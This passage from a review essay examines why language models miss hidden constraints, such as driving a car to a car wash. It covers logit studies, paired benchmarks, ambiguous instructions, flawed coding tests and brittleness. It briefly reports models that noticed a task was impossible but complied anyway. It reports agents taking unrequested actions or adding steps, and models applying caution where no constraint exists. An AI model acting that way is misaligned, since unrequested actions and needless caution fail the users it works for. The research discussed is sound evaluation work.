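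This is the best evidence in the car-wash literature that a model's answer varies with its reading of the task, which here was written down. But the model wrote the task line itself, so whatever inclined it towards "walk" may also have shaped that line. An experimenter could test this by writing the line for the model and checking whether the answer matches it. The study also had no version in which walking was right, so a prompt that merely made the model favour driving would have produced the same score.

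After each wrong answer, the experimenter asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" When the original prompt contained only the question, the model then corrected itself in 95% of cases. It evidently had the relevant knowledge, but the follow-up gives away the answer, and the study itself describes it as leading. When the model had first written out the situation, task, action and result and still chosen walking, it corrected itself in only two cases out of three.

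Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did well with the same structured prompt alone and badly when the structure sat inside a long commercial prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes this to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state its conclusion before it has reasoned. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. Of the 20 replies to one of the two long prompts, 2 recommended driving and mentioned this constraint, 4 recommended driving without mentioning it, and 5 mentioned it without recommending driving. At least in the replies that mentioned the constraint and still recommended walking, the model had the decisive fact but did not base its recommendation on it.

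### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues took a more exact approach. In seven models with publicly available weights, they measured how strongly each model leaned towards either answer and watched how that leaning changed with distance. Their score is

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. The scores are natural logarithms, so 2.4 means odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of walking. They calculated the score for six phrasings of the car-wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is the right answer at every distance. For comparison, they did the same with questions about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

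In all seven models, the car-wash scores fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee-shop scores did. The correlations between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car's presence as decisive would favour driving at every distance, so its car-wash curve would be flat.

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Favours driving for coffee from | Favours driving to car wash from |
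|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving at the distance in the question, and it did so for all six phrasings. Its curve falls with distance like the others. It gets the car wash question right because its preference for walking is weak for any trip, even ten metres for a coffee, so a modest shift towards driving is enough to make driving its answer.

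These scores show which answer a model leans towards at one fixed point in its output, where Li and colleagues inserted the word "Final:", not its considered advice. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that succeeded here, was right in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where it wrote out an answer.

The curves also test whether the model assumes the car is already at the car wash. If so, the owner only has to get there, as with a trip to the coffee shop. A model that consistently made this assumption should therefore produce the same curve for the car wash as for the coffee shop. None of the seven models did.

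The misreading could still explain these results if the model almost always assumes that the car is already at the car wash. That explanation needs a further assumption, such as that a longer distance makes the model less likely to think the car is there. At 10 metres, Qwen3-4B favoured walking to the car wash by 12.8, or odds of about 360,000 to 1. If it chose driving whenever it took the car to be at home, it took the car to be at home in at most about one in 360,000 cases. If that rate stayed the same at longer distances, its two curves should turn towards driving at practically the same distance, but the car-wash curve turned at 1 kilometre and the coffee-shop curve at 10.

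The explanation that the model read the question differently fits the results better in another scenario, which concerns a flat tyre and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Qwen3.5-27B scored +2.0 at 10 metres, well below its +6.1 for coffee, but both curves turned at 3 kilometres and the average shift was only −0.2. A mixture of two readings would produce similar results. However, the scenario is a poor test because Li and colleagues count driving as the right answer, but elsewhere give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something one cannot properly do.

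The word "car" could also explain the shift. It appears in the car-wash questions but not in the coffee-shop questions, and it may make "drive" more likely whatever the speaker wants. A model that misread the question could therefore still show a shift. When Li and colleagues blanked out or replaced the phrase that stated the goal, the scores moved only a little and in no consistent direction, whereas changing the distance phrase moved every model towards driving. The size of the difference between these effects depended heavily on the replacement words, so they treat it as a rough indication. A better comparison would keep the car wash and the wording and change a single fact.

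### Which constraints models miss

Before making such comparisons, Li and colleagues checked how widespread the problem was. Their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) has 500 everyday questions in which something obvious, such as a short distance or a low price, may point to the wrong option. They ran each of 14 models ten times on every question.

The models averaged 84.2% accuracy when a hidden constraint applied. They did worst on what Li and colleagues call presence constraints, where an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. They averaged 61.5% on these, with GPT-5.4 at 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout at 29.4%, and 12 of the 14 models found them the hardest kind. The models did far better when the chosen method could not work, as in carrying a sofa on foot (91.0%), or when a precondition was not met (93.3%). They scored 83.9% when a business did not offer the service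 and 81.7% when a step or an opening time was the obstacle.

This unevenness counts against the view that models always take requests too literally or cannot reason about anything unstated. Models usually supply the missing fact, but they often miss one particular kind of fact. They also do better when the misleading cue is weaker. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. A car wash "literally 50 meters" away causes more errors than one two miles away, although the distance doesn't affect the answer.

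### Paired questions and selectivity

HOB also contained versions of its questions without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on those than on the originals. A model might get the originals right because it generally prefers the more cautious option. HOB's results are not enough to establish this, because the two versions of a question differed by ten words on average, and any of those words might have changed the answer.

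Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions that differ as little as possible. In one pair, the only change is from a couch to a lamp, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version independently. A pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the better option in both versions and the change reversed their preference. Li and colleagues fixed the questions and the main analysis before querying any model, then ran ten models seven times on each version.

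The measure they use is selectivity:

S = P(C when the constraint applies) − P(C when it has been removed)

where C is the option that the constraint requires, such as driving. A model that always takes the constraint into account, and only when it applies, scores 1. A model that always recommends driving is right every time the car has to come along, but its selectivity is 0, because it would also drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that always recommends walking scores 0 as well. Paired questions thus expose the lucky successes that the formula calls b.

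| | Chose C when constraint applied | Chose C when constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
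| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models were more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there than to miss one that was. An ordinary test, which uses only questions with the constraint, would therefore overrate them all. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and would come first in such a test, but it comes fourth on selectivity because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually still chose the cautious option after the constraint was removed. GPT-5.4 would score 92% on the ordinary test, but it scores 80.5% when questions with and without the constraint count equally.

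Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, and the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the model's score (0.82 to 0.92), so the result does not show that the model is better than people at this. The human figure is also probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the raters' own judgments to choose the questions and threw out those on which the raters disagreed. Fresh raters would probably agree less often. The raters were also 22 trained annotators, who may have read more carefully than people answering an online survey.

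Models again did worst on the car-wash type of constraint. When it applied, they chose the right option 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types. GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors of this kind. Li and colleagues ran these tests in July 2026, and no published results appear to cover models released since September. The viral question may also have been in some models' training data. Paired scoring partly corrects for this, since a memorised "drive" gets no credit when the right answer changes.

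CORE-100 also has control clauses. One version of each question adds a clause stating the missing fact (the couch is far too heavy to carry), and another adds an irrelevant clause of similar length (the couch has a light grey fabric cover). The irrelevant clause made almost no difference to accuracy. Stating the fact raised accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and 7 or less for the others. When the question included the fact, even the weakest models chose correctly at least about 95% of the time.

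These models can therefore act on the constraint once it is stated, so their failures don't come from an inability to work out what a heavy couch implies. It is less clear why they need it stated. They may have read the question as being about convenience, or they may have read it as intended and overlooked the weight. The added clause would fix either problem, so the improvement doesn't show which one occurred, and the clause also nearly gives the answer away. A matching clause in the lamp version would have shown whether the models use such remarks or just become more cautious when one appears, but the test didn't include one.

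### Prompts that raise accuracy but not selectivity

The structured prompt that helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash had not been tested on a question where walking was the right answer. Li and colleagues tested three prompts of that kind on both versions of their questions. They told models to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Testing each prompt on four models gave 12 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only one showed a reliable gain in selectivity, with DeepSeek R1's score rising by 0.041 when it was told to break down the goal. Half of the estimates were negative.

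Listing conditions is the most instructive case because it seemed to work on HOB, where the share of questions GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 65.8% to 74.8% with that prompt. On CORE-100, the same prompt did not change the model's accuracy when the constraint applied, and it made the model 5 percentage points more likely to apply the constraint when it was absent. The model's selectivity fell by 0.044.

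GPT-5.4's gain on HOB may not have been only extra caution, since it also improved there by 12 points on questions without the constraint. The two benchmarks differ in how Li and colleagues built the pairs, in answer format and in scoring, and the researchers say they cannot attribute the disagreement to any one of these. Llama 4 Scout's overall score on HOB was misleading. It rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but accuracy on questions with a hidden constraint, which the prompt was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

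A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable and to check whether their answer would still work. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied constraints that weren't present about 43% of the time, up from 12%. Its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53, but its accuracy on the ordinary questions barely changed, so a developer who tested only those questions would have missed the harm.

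Automatic graders can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to questions without the constraint, but gave it notes written for the version with the constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With neutral notes, it agreed with the answer key every time.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A low selectivity score does not show whether a model missed the constraint or noticed it and ignored it. Wu and colleagues designed their impossible tasks partly to distinguish these cases. A user might ask for a detailed plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The request includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A response counts as correct only if it says the task is impossible and does not then give a plan.

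Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8% correct, and eight models scored below 30%. GLM-5.1 shows why the two kinds of failure need separate counts. It recognised the problem but complied anyway in 44.0% of tasks, more often than it produced the plan without any objection (28.6%) or responded correctly (27.1%). Claude Opus 4.7 missed the problem (31.1%) more often than it noticed it and complied (13.5%).

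Wu and colleagues then returned to tasks where models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant facts separately from the original request. The models could often supply those facts, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the request suppresses knowledge the models have. This fits the car-wash reply, which recommended walking and then explained why the car had to be there. But asking about the impossible step on its own also draws attention to it, so part of the improvement may come from that hint.

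The overall scores are a poor guide to everyday use because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model failed and rewrote the ones it recognized as impossible. Every task was impossible, so a model that had learned to look for a catch in every request would do well. Pairing each task with a possible one, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon, would show whether models object only when they should.

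### Evidence from inside models

All these results come from what models write or how likely they are to write it. Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. In an early example, they studied a mistake that many chat assistants made in 2024, which was to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

The error could well be a misreading, because 9.11 does come after 9.8 in several familiar systems. Software version 9.11 follows version 9.8, 11 September follows 8 September, and Bible verse 9:11 follows 9:8. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, examined the error in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Their software listed the internal units, or neurons, that were most active while the model processed the question, with automatically written descriptions of what each usually responds to. Some were linked to the September 11 attacks and others to Bible verses.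 When the researchers switched these neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

This experiment avoids the main weakness of a clarification because the question stayed the same and nobody told the model anything about decimals. The ability to compare the two numbers must therefore already have been there in some form. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model had "read" 9.11 as a date or a verse. Neurons usually take part in many different computations, and an automatic description may capture only one of them. With two possible answers, switching off a group of neurons can also flip the result by accident. The explanation is more convincing if the same change helps with many pairs of decimals and switching off other neurons does not.

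Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a more general signal. They recorded the internal state of several models between reading a request and answering it, and found a pattern that predicted whether the answer would comply. The pattern carried over to new tasks, but not to new types of instruction. When the researchers shifted the internal state in the direction associated with compliance, the models followed instructions more often. The pattern depended more on how the prompt was phrased than on how hard the task was.

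The last finding suggests that some failures begin with how a model processes the wording, before it attempts the task. It does not show that the model interpreted the instruction differently, since a weak or muddled representation of the right reading could have the same effect. The instructions were also explicit, such as to include a certain keyword, whereas the car-wash question depends on something unstated.

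Li and colleagues see internal measurements on paired questions as a natural next step. If a model gives the same answer for the couch and the lamp, a researcher could check whether its internal state reflects the difference in weight when it answers. If it does, and changing that part of the state changes the answer, the model represented the constraint, but the constraint had too little influence on the answer. If the state contains no trace of the difference, the model failed earlier, by not including the constraint in its interpretation of the situation.

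## Ambiguous instructions and flawed tests

A model sometimes appears to fail because the request left out something no reader could have known, or because the test rejects correct answers. In these cases, looking inside the model can't show where it went wrong, because the mistake is in the request or the test.

### What an instruction leaves open

An instruction is underspecified when its wording allows several actions but the speaker would accept only some of them. The words in "Book a table for Friday" are clear, but they don't give a time, restaurant or number of guests. A request for "third-quarter" figures is instead ambiguous, because the phrase has two meanings and the hearer has to choose between them.

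A hidden constraint differs from an ambiguous instruction because any competent listener can infer it. For example, someone asked to find a restaurant for Friday knows without asking that it should be open that day.

Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on who receives it. A secretary who has worked for her boss for ten years may know that he always eats at one o'clock, at the same place, with the same colleague, so a request to book lunch is clear to her. A language model meeting a user for the first time lacks this background. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares Claude to "a brilliant but new employee" and suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context, because if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too.

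The same check helps assign blame after a failure. If capable people with no more information than the model can't tell what the user wanted, the instruction was underspecified. If nearly all of them can tell and the model still fails, the fault is probably the model's. The car-wash question falls in between, since most people in Wunderlich's survey got it right but more than a quarter did not.

Writing longer instructions helps only up to a point. John McCarthy illustrated this in 1980 with the old puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a small boat. Anyone who solves it assumes that the boat has oars and doesn't leak, and that there is no bridge nearby. The puzzle could rule out a bridge, but then someone could propose a helicopter. McCarthy called the difficulty of stating every such condition the qualification problem.

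People who write instructions for AI models run into this problem in practice. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a rule in the old system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that the model should write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. The rule was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for code complicated enough to need a longer explanation. Under the new rule, the model should write code that reads like the code around it. This rule also has exceptions, such as when the surrounding code is badly commented, but it brings the model closer to what the user is likely to want. Anthropic removed over 80% of this system prompt for its newer models and reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

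Users also can't write down what they don't notice. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "unknown knowns" for requirements so obvious to the user that he would never state them, though he would recognise them if he saw them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time by default, but results from underspecified prompts were about twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed. Putting every requirement into the prompt did not reliably help, because models lost track of long lists and some requirements conflicted.

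### Guessing, asking and refusing

An agent that meets a gap can guess, ask or decline. A simple calculation covers the choice between guessing and asking. If p is the chance that the best guess is acceptable, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of interrupting the user, then asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a coding agent is 90% sure which database the user wants. A wrong choice would waste an hour, and a question would take two minutes of the user's time. Guessing would waste six minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent is 90% sure about a colour that takes five minutes to change, guessing would waste only half a minute on average, so it should guess. Both calculations assume that the user's reply settles the matter.

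Anthropic's advice to developers follows much the same logic. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* suggests telling the model to make routine decisions itself and to check in only when different readings "would lead to materially different work". *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says to pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and information that only the user has. For unattended agents, c is large because a question stops the work until somebody returns, so the guide offers a different instruction that tells them to go ahead with reversible steps that follow from the original request.

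Declining is the right choice when no answer to a clarifying question could make the task acceptable. If a user wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, he should be told that it won't work rather than asked how much water.

The calculation is useless to an agent that doesn't notice the gap, because the agent will assume p is close to one. Several experiments have tested whether models notice. In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave models reasoning problems that each lacked one fact, along with a list of questions from which to pick the one that would make the problem solvable. The best models did well on school mathematics but were right only about 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning. Models had this difficulty even with problems they could solve when nothing was missing, so being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee knowing what to ask. Since the models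 only had to choose from a list, the results don't show how often they would have asked unprompted.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, which include questions with missing details, false premises or no known answer. A good response to these questions withholds a definite answer. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at this on average. A plausible reason is that such training usually rewards final answers that can be graded automatically, and this grading gives no reward for requesting more information.

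The most informative experiment for practical purposes tested programming agents. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) used reports of real software bugs, which a model rewrote to leave out important details. Agents worked from the full report, from the vague report alone, or from the vague report with a simulated user who had read the original and could answer questions. Being able to ask raised success on the vague reports by up to 74% relative to working alone. But the agents seldom asked on their own, and most still had trouble telling a vague report from a complete one when the experimenters encouraged them to ask.

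These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 is better at handling ambiguous requests, but gives no figures. A model that notices a gap may also fail to act on it. GLM-5.1 recognised that tasks were impossible and produced the plan anyway. Users can make a model more likely to ask questions by telling it to. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote Anthropic's field guide, has Claude interview him before a project, one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the design.

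### Following the words or inferring the wish

The company that trains a model partly decides how much the model reads into a request. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results, because Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally", whereas earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. Anthropic presented this as an improvement in following instructions and advised users to adjust their prompts.

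According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model's successor, Opus 4.8, does not extend an instruction from one item to the next on its own and "does not infer requests you didn't make". A user who wants a format in every section, not just the first, has to say so. This tendency is strongest when the user sets the model to low effort. Anthropic says the benefit is precision, particularly in automated pipelines, where a developer has tuned the prompt and wants the same behaviour every time.

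Anthropic gives an example from code review. A developer may have told an older model to report only serious problems, or not to nitpick, and it reported many minor ones anyway. Given the same instruction, Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find the same bugs, but leave out those it judges not serious enough. The share of real bugs that reach the developer can therefore fall even though the model has become better at finding them. Anyone who judged the model by its reports would conclude that it had become less capable, when it had only followed an instruction that its predecessor partly ignored. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding, with an estimate of its severity, and filtering the list afterwards.

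A model that infers more about what a user wants makes different mistakes. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. Claude Opus 5 can add steps to a task or apply its own view of what the task should be. But when asked to report only severe bugs, Opus 5 may take the request literally and report fewer, so the same model can read some instructions too broadly and others too narrowly. An unwanted draft does little harm, but taking unrequested actions is dangerous in an agent that can delete files or restart servers. Anthropic therefore recommends telling Fable 5 that when a user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud, it should report what it finds and stop.

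The correct reading of some requests depends on the setting. If a user asks, "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes offer suggestions when the user wanted it to make the changes. Anthropic gives developers two opposite passages for the system prompt. With the first, the model should make changes by default and infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear. With the second, it should give information and recommendations unless the user explicitly asks for changes. Editing the file in response to this request is therefore correct only under the first passage. A user may well mistake the developer's choice of passage for a failure of understanding by the model.

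Giving reasons can narrow the gap between the two styles. In one of Anthropic's examples, a ban on ellipses works less well than explaining that a machine will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. Given that reason, a model can also avoid other symbols that cause the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly advises developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose its method, since prompts that prescribe too much can lead to "overly mechanical answers". This advice comes from the companies that sell the models, mostly without published measurements. It does show that literal-mindedness can be a product decision that changes with the next release, so it is a poor measure of how much a model can understand.

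### A weaker model that passed by being literal

A stronger model can lose marks because it assumes more. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) found this in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, while studying programming tasks that models repeatedly fail. They gave six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four widely used benchmarks. All six models failed 114 of the tasks, 76 of which came from BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 difficult tasks that rely on existing software libraries.

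The complexity of the correct program explained only some of the failures. On one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, models failed more often when the correct program was long and had many branches, but on the other three the relationship was weak. Sharifloo and colleagues read the failed programs and found 45 tasks in which at least some models had treated the problem as a more familiar one. In one, a program had to check whether a string of square brackets contained a valid sequence with one pair nested inside another. All six models wrote a variant of the standard exercise on balanced brackets. The prompt was clear enough, so these were ordinary misreadings.

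Other failures had more to do with the tests. In BigCodeBench-Hard, prompts often left out details that the tests required, such as the column names in an output file. A model had to guess the names, and passed only if it guessed the ones the test expected or wrote a program that accepted several. Sharifloo and colleagues conclude that some failures do not reflect weaknesses of the models, though they don't count how many.

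| Tasks failed | HumanEval (164) | MBPP (378) | LiveCodeBench (175) | BigCodeBench-Hard (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 11 | 54 | 109 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 32 | 100 | 101 |

Llama 3.3 70B was among the weakest models on the first three benchmarks and the best of the six on the last. Its extra successes there often came from reading the instructions simply or literally. In one task, a program had to go through the addresses in a computer network. By convention, the first and last addresses in such a range are reserved and not assigned to individual machines. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped both, as an experienced programmer might. Llama included every address, as the prompt asked, and passed.

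The test may not have been at fault here. The prompt asked for all the addresses, and a user who meant that would have been annoyed by Claude's program. The missing column names are a better example of a bad test, because no reading of the prompt would have revealed them. Llama also led by only eight tasks out of 148, with a single attempt at each, and Sharifloo and colleagues say only that the pattern "may illustrate" something more general. Still, if a score falls as models get better at guessing what programmers usually want, it partly measures how well the models' habits match those of the person who wrote the test.

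### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

Faulty tests also turned up in SWE-bench, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. In each task, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and has to change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests, taken from the fix the project's programmers wrote, check whether the change works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that software engineers had already screened for fairness.

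In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those tasks that its models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a detail of the original fix that was missing from the bug report, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for features not described in the report. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of progress and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken.

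The SWE-bench Pro figure is an estimate for the whole set, while the 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because models had trouble with them, where bad tests would be expected. Those bad tests affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The audit did not examine the other 362 tasks in the same way, so the true share with bad tests could be higher.

A failure on a flawed test is uninformative, but it should not be counted as a success, because the model may have written a bad fix anyway. The reviewers found no such flaw in about 56 of the 138 audited tasks, so the models' failures on those tasks still count against them. OpenAI has an interest in exposing bad tests, since they lower its own products' scores. But it also reported that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data, which makes high scores less impressive. A benchmark can underrate models on some tasks and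 overrate them on others, and the two errors need not cancel out.

The audits also don't help explain failures like the car-wash answer. A model that fails a coding task because it picked the wrong name for a function had no way to learn the right one, but the man with the dirty car gave the assistant all the information it needed.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The argument over bad tests was most public in June 2025, after Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested how well "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning, cope as problems get harder. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, and checked the answers exactly with a simulator.

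- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row must change places by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of people, each made up of an actor and an agent, cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
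- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

On the easiest versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds' accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even when given the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

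Alex Lawsen soon published a reply that listed the AI model Claude Opus as its first author. It made three objections. First, the full solution to a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle was longer than the models could produce, and some models had said they were cutting the list of moves short. Second, some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Third, several models succeeded with 15 disks when asked to write a program that would print the moves. Lawsen later said that he had written the piece partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the objections have to be judged on their merits.

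The output limit explains the models' failures on the largest towers, but they were already failing at around eight to ten disks, where the answer would still fit. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a limit of 64,000 tokens in Apple's tests. If a move takes about ten tokens, that is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13, or for 11 disks if the model first writes out the whole list in its reasoning.

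Strict marking better explains some of the drop. One wrong move makes the whole solution count as wrong, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, would solve 8 disks in 77% of attempts, 10 disks in 36%, and 15 disks almost never. The score can therefore fall steeply at a given size without any change in the model's method.

Lawsen was right about the River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, no sequence of crossings works for six or more pairs. Apple marked every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, although the correct answer was that they are impossible. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves, so neither an impossible task nor a limit on output length explains that failure. The same model could list the 31 moves for a five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost without error.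 Shojaee and colleagues suggested that it had seen few River Crossing puzzles of that size in training.

The program shows that the models knew the method, which appears in many textbooks. It doesn't show that they could carry it out by hand, which is what Apple had tested. A mistake in carrying it out counts as a failure of reasoning only if reasoning includes careful execution.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the pressure on output length, but the models still began to fail at about eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Solvable puzzles that large need a boat for at least four people, and four seats allow an easy method. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back,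 and they repeat this until everybody is across. Adding pairs makes the answer longer but hardly any harder to find, so the models' success is not a complete reversal of the earlier result.

Some of the failures Apple reported therefore came from flaws in its test, and others came from the models. All of these results are from early 2025 systems, so they provide little evidence about a current agent that can write and run a program for the puzzle.

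### Questions whose answers nobody needs

In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Advait Sarkar (2025) offers another defense of the models' silly answers that became famous in 2024, such as the advice to eat at least one small rock a day. People who ask such a question already know how many rocks to eat. They want something funny to show others, and a sensible reply would disappoint them. Sarkar calls the silly answer superficially incorrect but "discursively" correct, because it gives these users what they want. He argues that once a question is well known, we can assume that almost everyone who asks it wants to join in the joke.

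He concludes that researchers shouldn't group such answers with real failures or use them to justify work on improving AI systems, because he thinks this can undermine concern about actual risks. He also mentions people who use the jokes to dismiss worries about jobs, arguing that a system that can't spell "strawberry" is no threat.

Sarkar is probably right about why most people repeat these questions, but users' motives don't explain why the model answered as it did. It recommended rocks because it treated a satirical article as advice, not because it recognised a joke and played along. Examiners also know the answers to their own questions, yet they still learn something about a candidate from a wrong answer.

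Some users are also misled. Sarkar accepts that people who lack the background to see the absurdity may believe the answer, especially when the mistake is less obvious than advice to eat rocks. He leaves those cases for later work, but they matter most for safety. A cook might sincerely ask how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, which is the question that the advice to use glue answers. A system that mistakes a web forum joke for a cooking tip could also mistake a plausible remark about medicines for sound advice, and nobody would be sharing that answer for fun.

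Sarkar also criticises the common defence that a model's wrong answer would have been right in some other setting, as when people justify "9.11 is higher than 9.9" by pointing to software versions or dates. He calls this defence brittle. Telling the model more about the setting may fail to correct the answer, while a small change of wording that adds no information often does correct it. If the model had simply mistaken the numbers for dates, the extra information should correct the answer and the rewording should not.

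## Brittleness in language models, image classifiers and Go programs

A system is probably brittle if harmlessly rewording a prompt can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Which changes are harmless depends on the task, so a test of brittleness needs a rule for identifying them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it keeps the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it.

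With that rule, one can write brittleness as a number. Let p(x) be the share of repeated runs in which a system succeeds at request x, and let x′ be the same request after a harmless change. Then, over many requests,

brittleness = average of |p(x) − p(x′)|

The bars mean that a change counts whether it causes a failure or fixes one. Most studies instead report the drop in the average score, in which the fixes cancel out some of the failures.

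Suppose a British user borrowed a library book on 3/4 for 30 days and asks when it is due back. The right answer is 3 May. A system that can't count past the end of a month lacks the ability to answer and will be wrong in every wording, so p is always zero. Another system varies randomly, answering 3 May in seven runs out of ten whatever the book, so p(x) − p(x′) is zero. A third has a stable but unusual reading. It always answers 3 April because it reads dates in the American order and counts from 4 March, and mentioning April once would correct it. A brittle system answers 3 May every time the book is a novel and 3 April every time it is an atlas.

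A misreading can explain a set of results only if some reading fits both the wrong answers and the right ones. The word "atlas" may have made the last system switch to American dates. If so, its error is a misreading, and the system is still brittle.

### Checking whether a word is in a list

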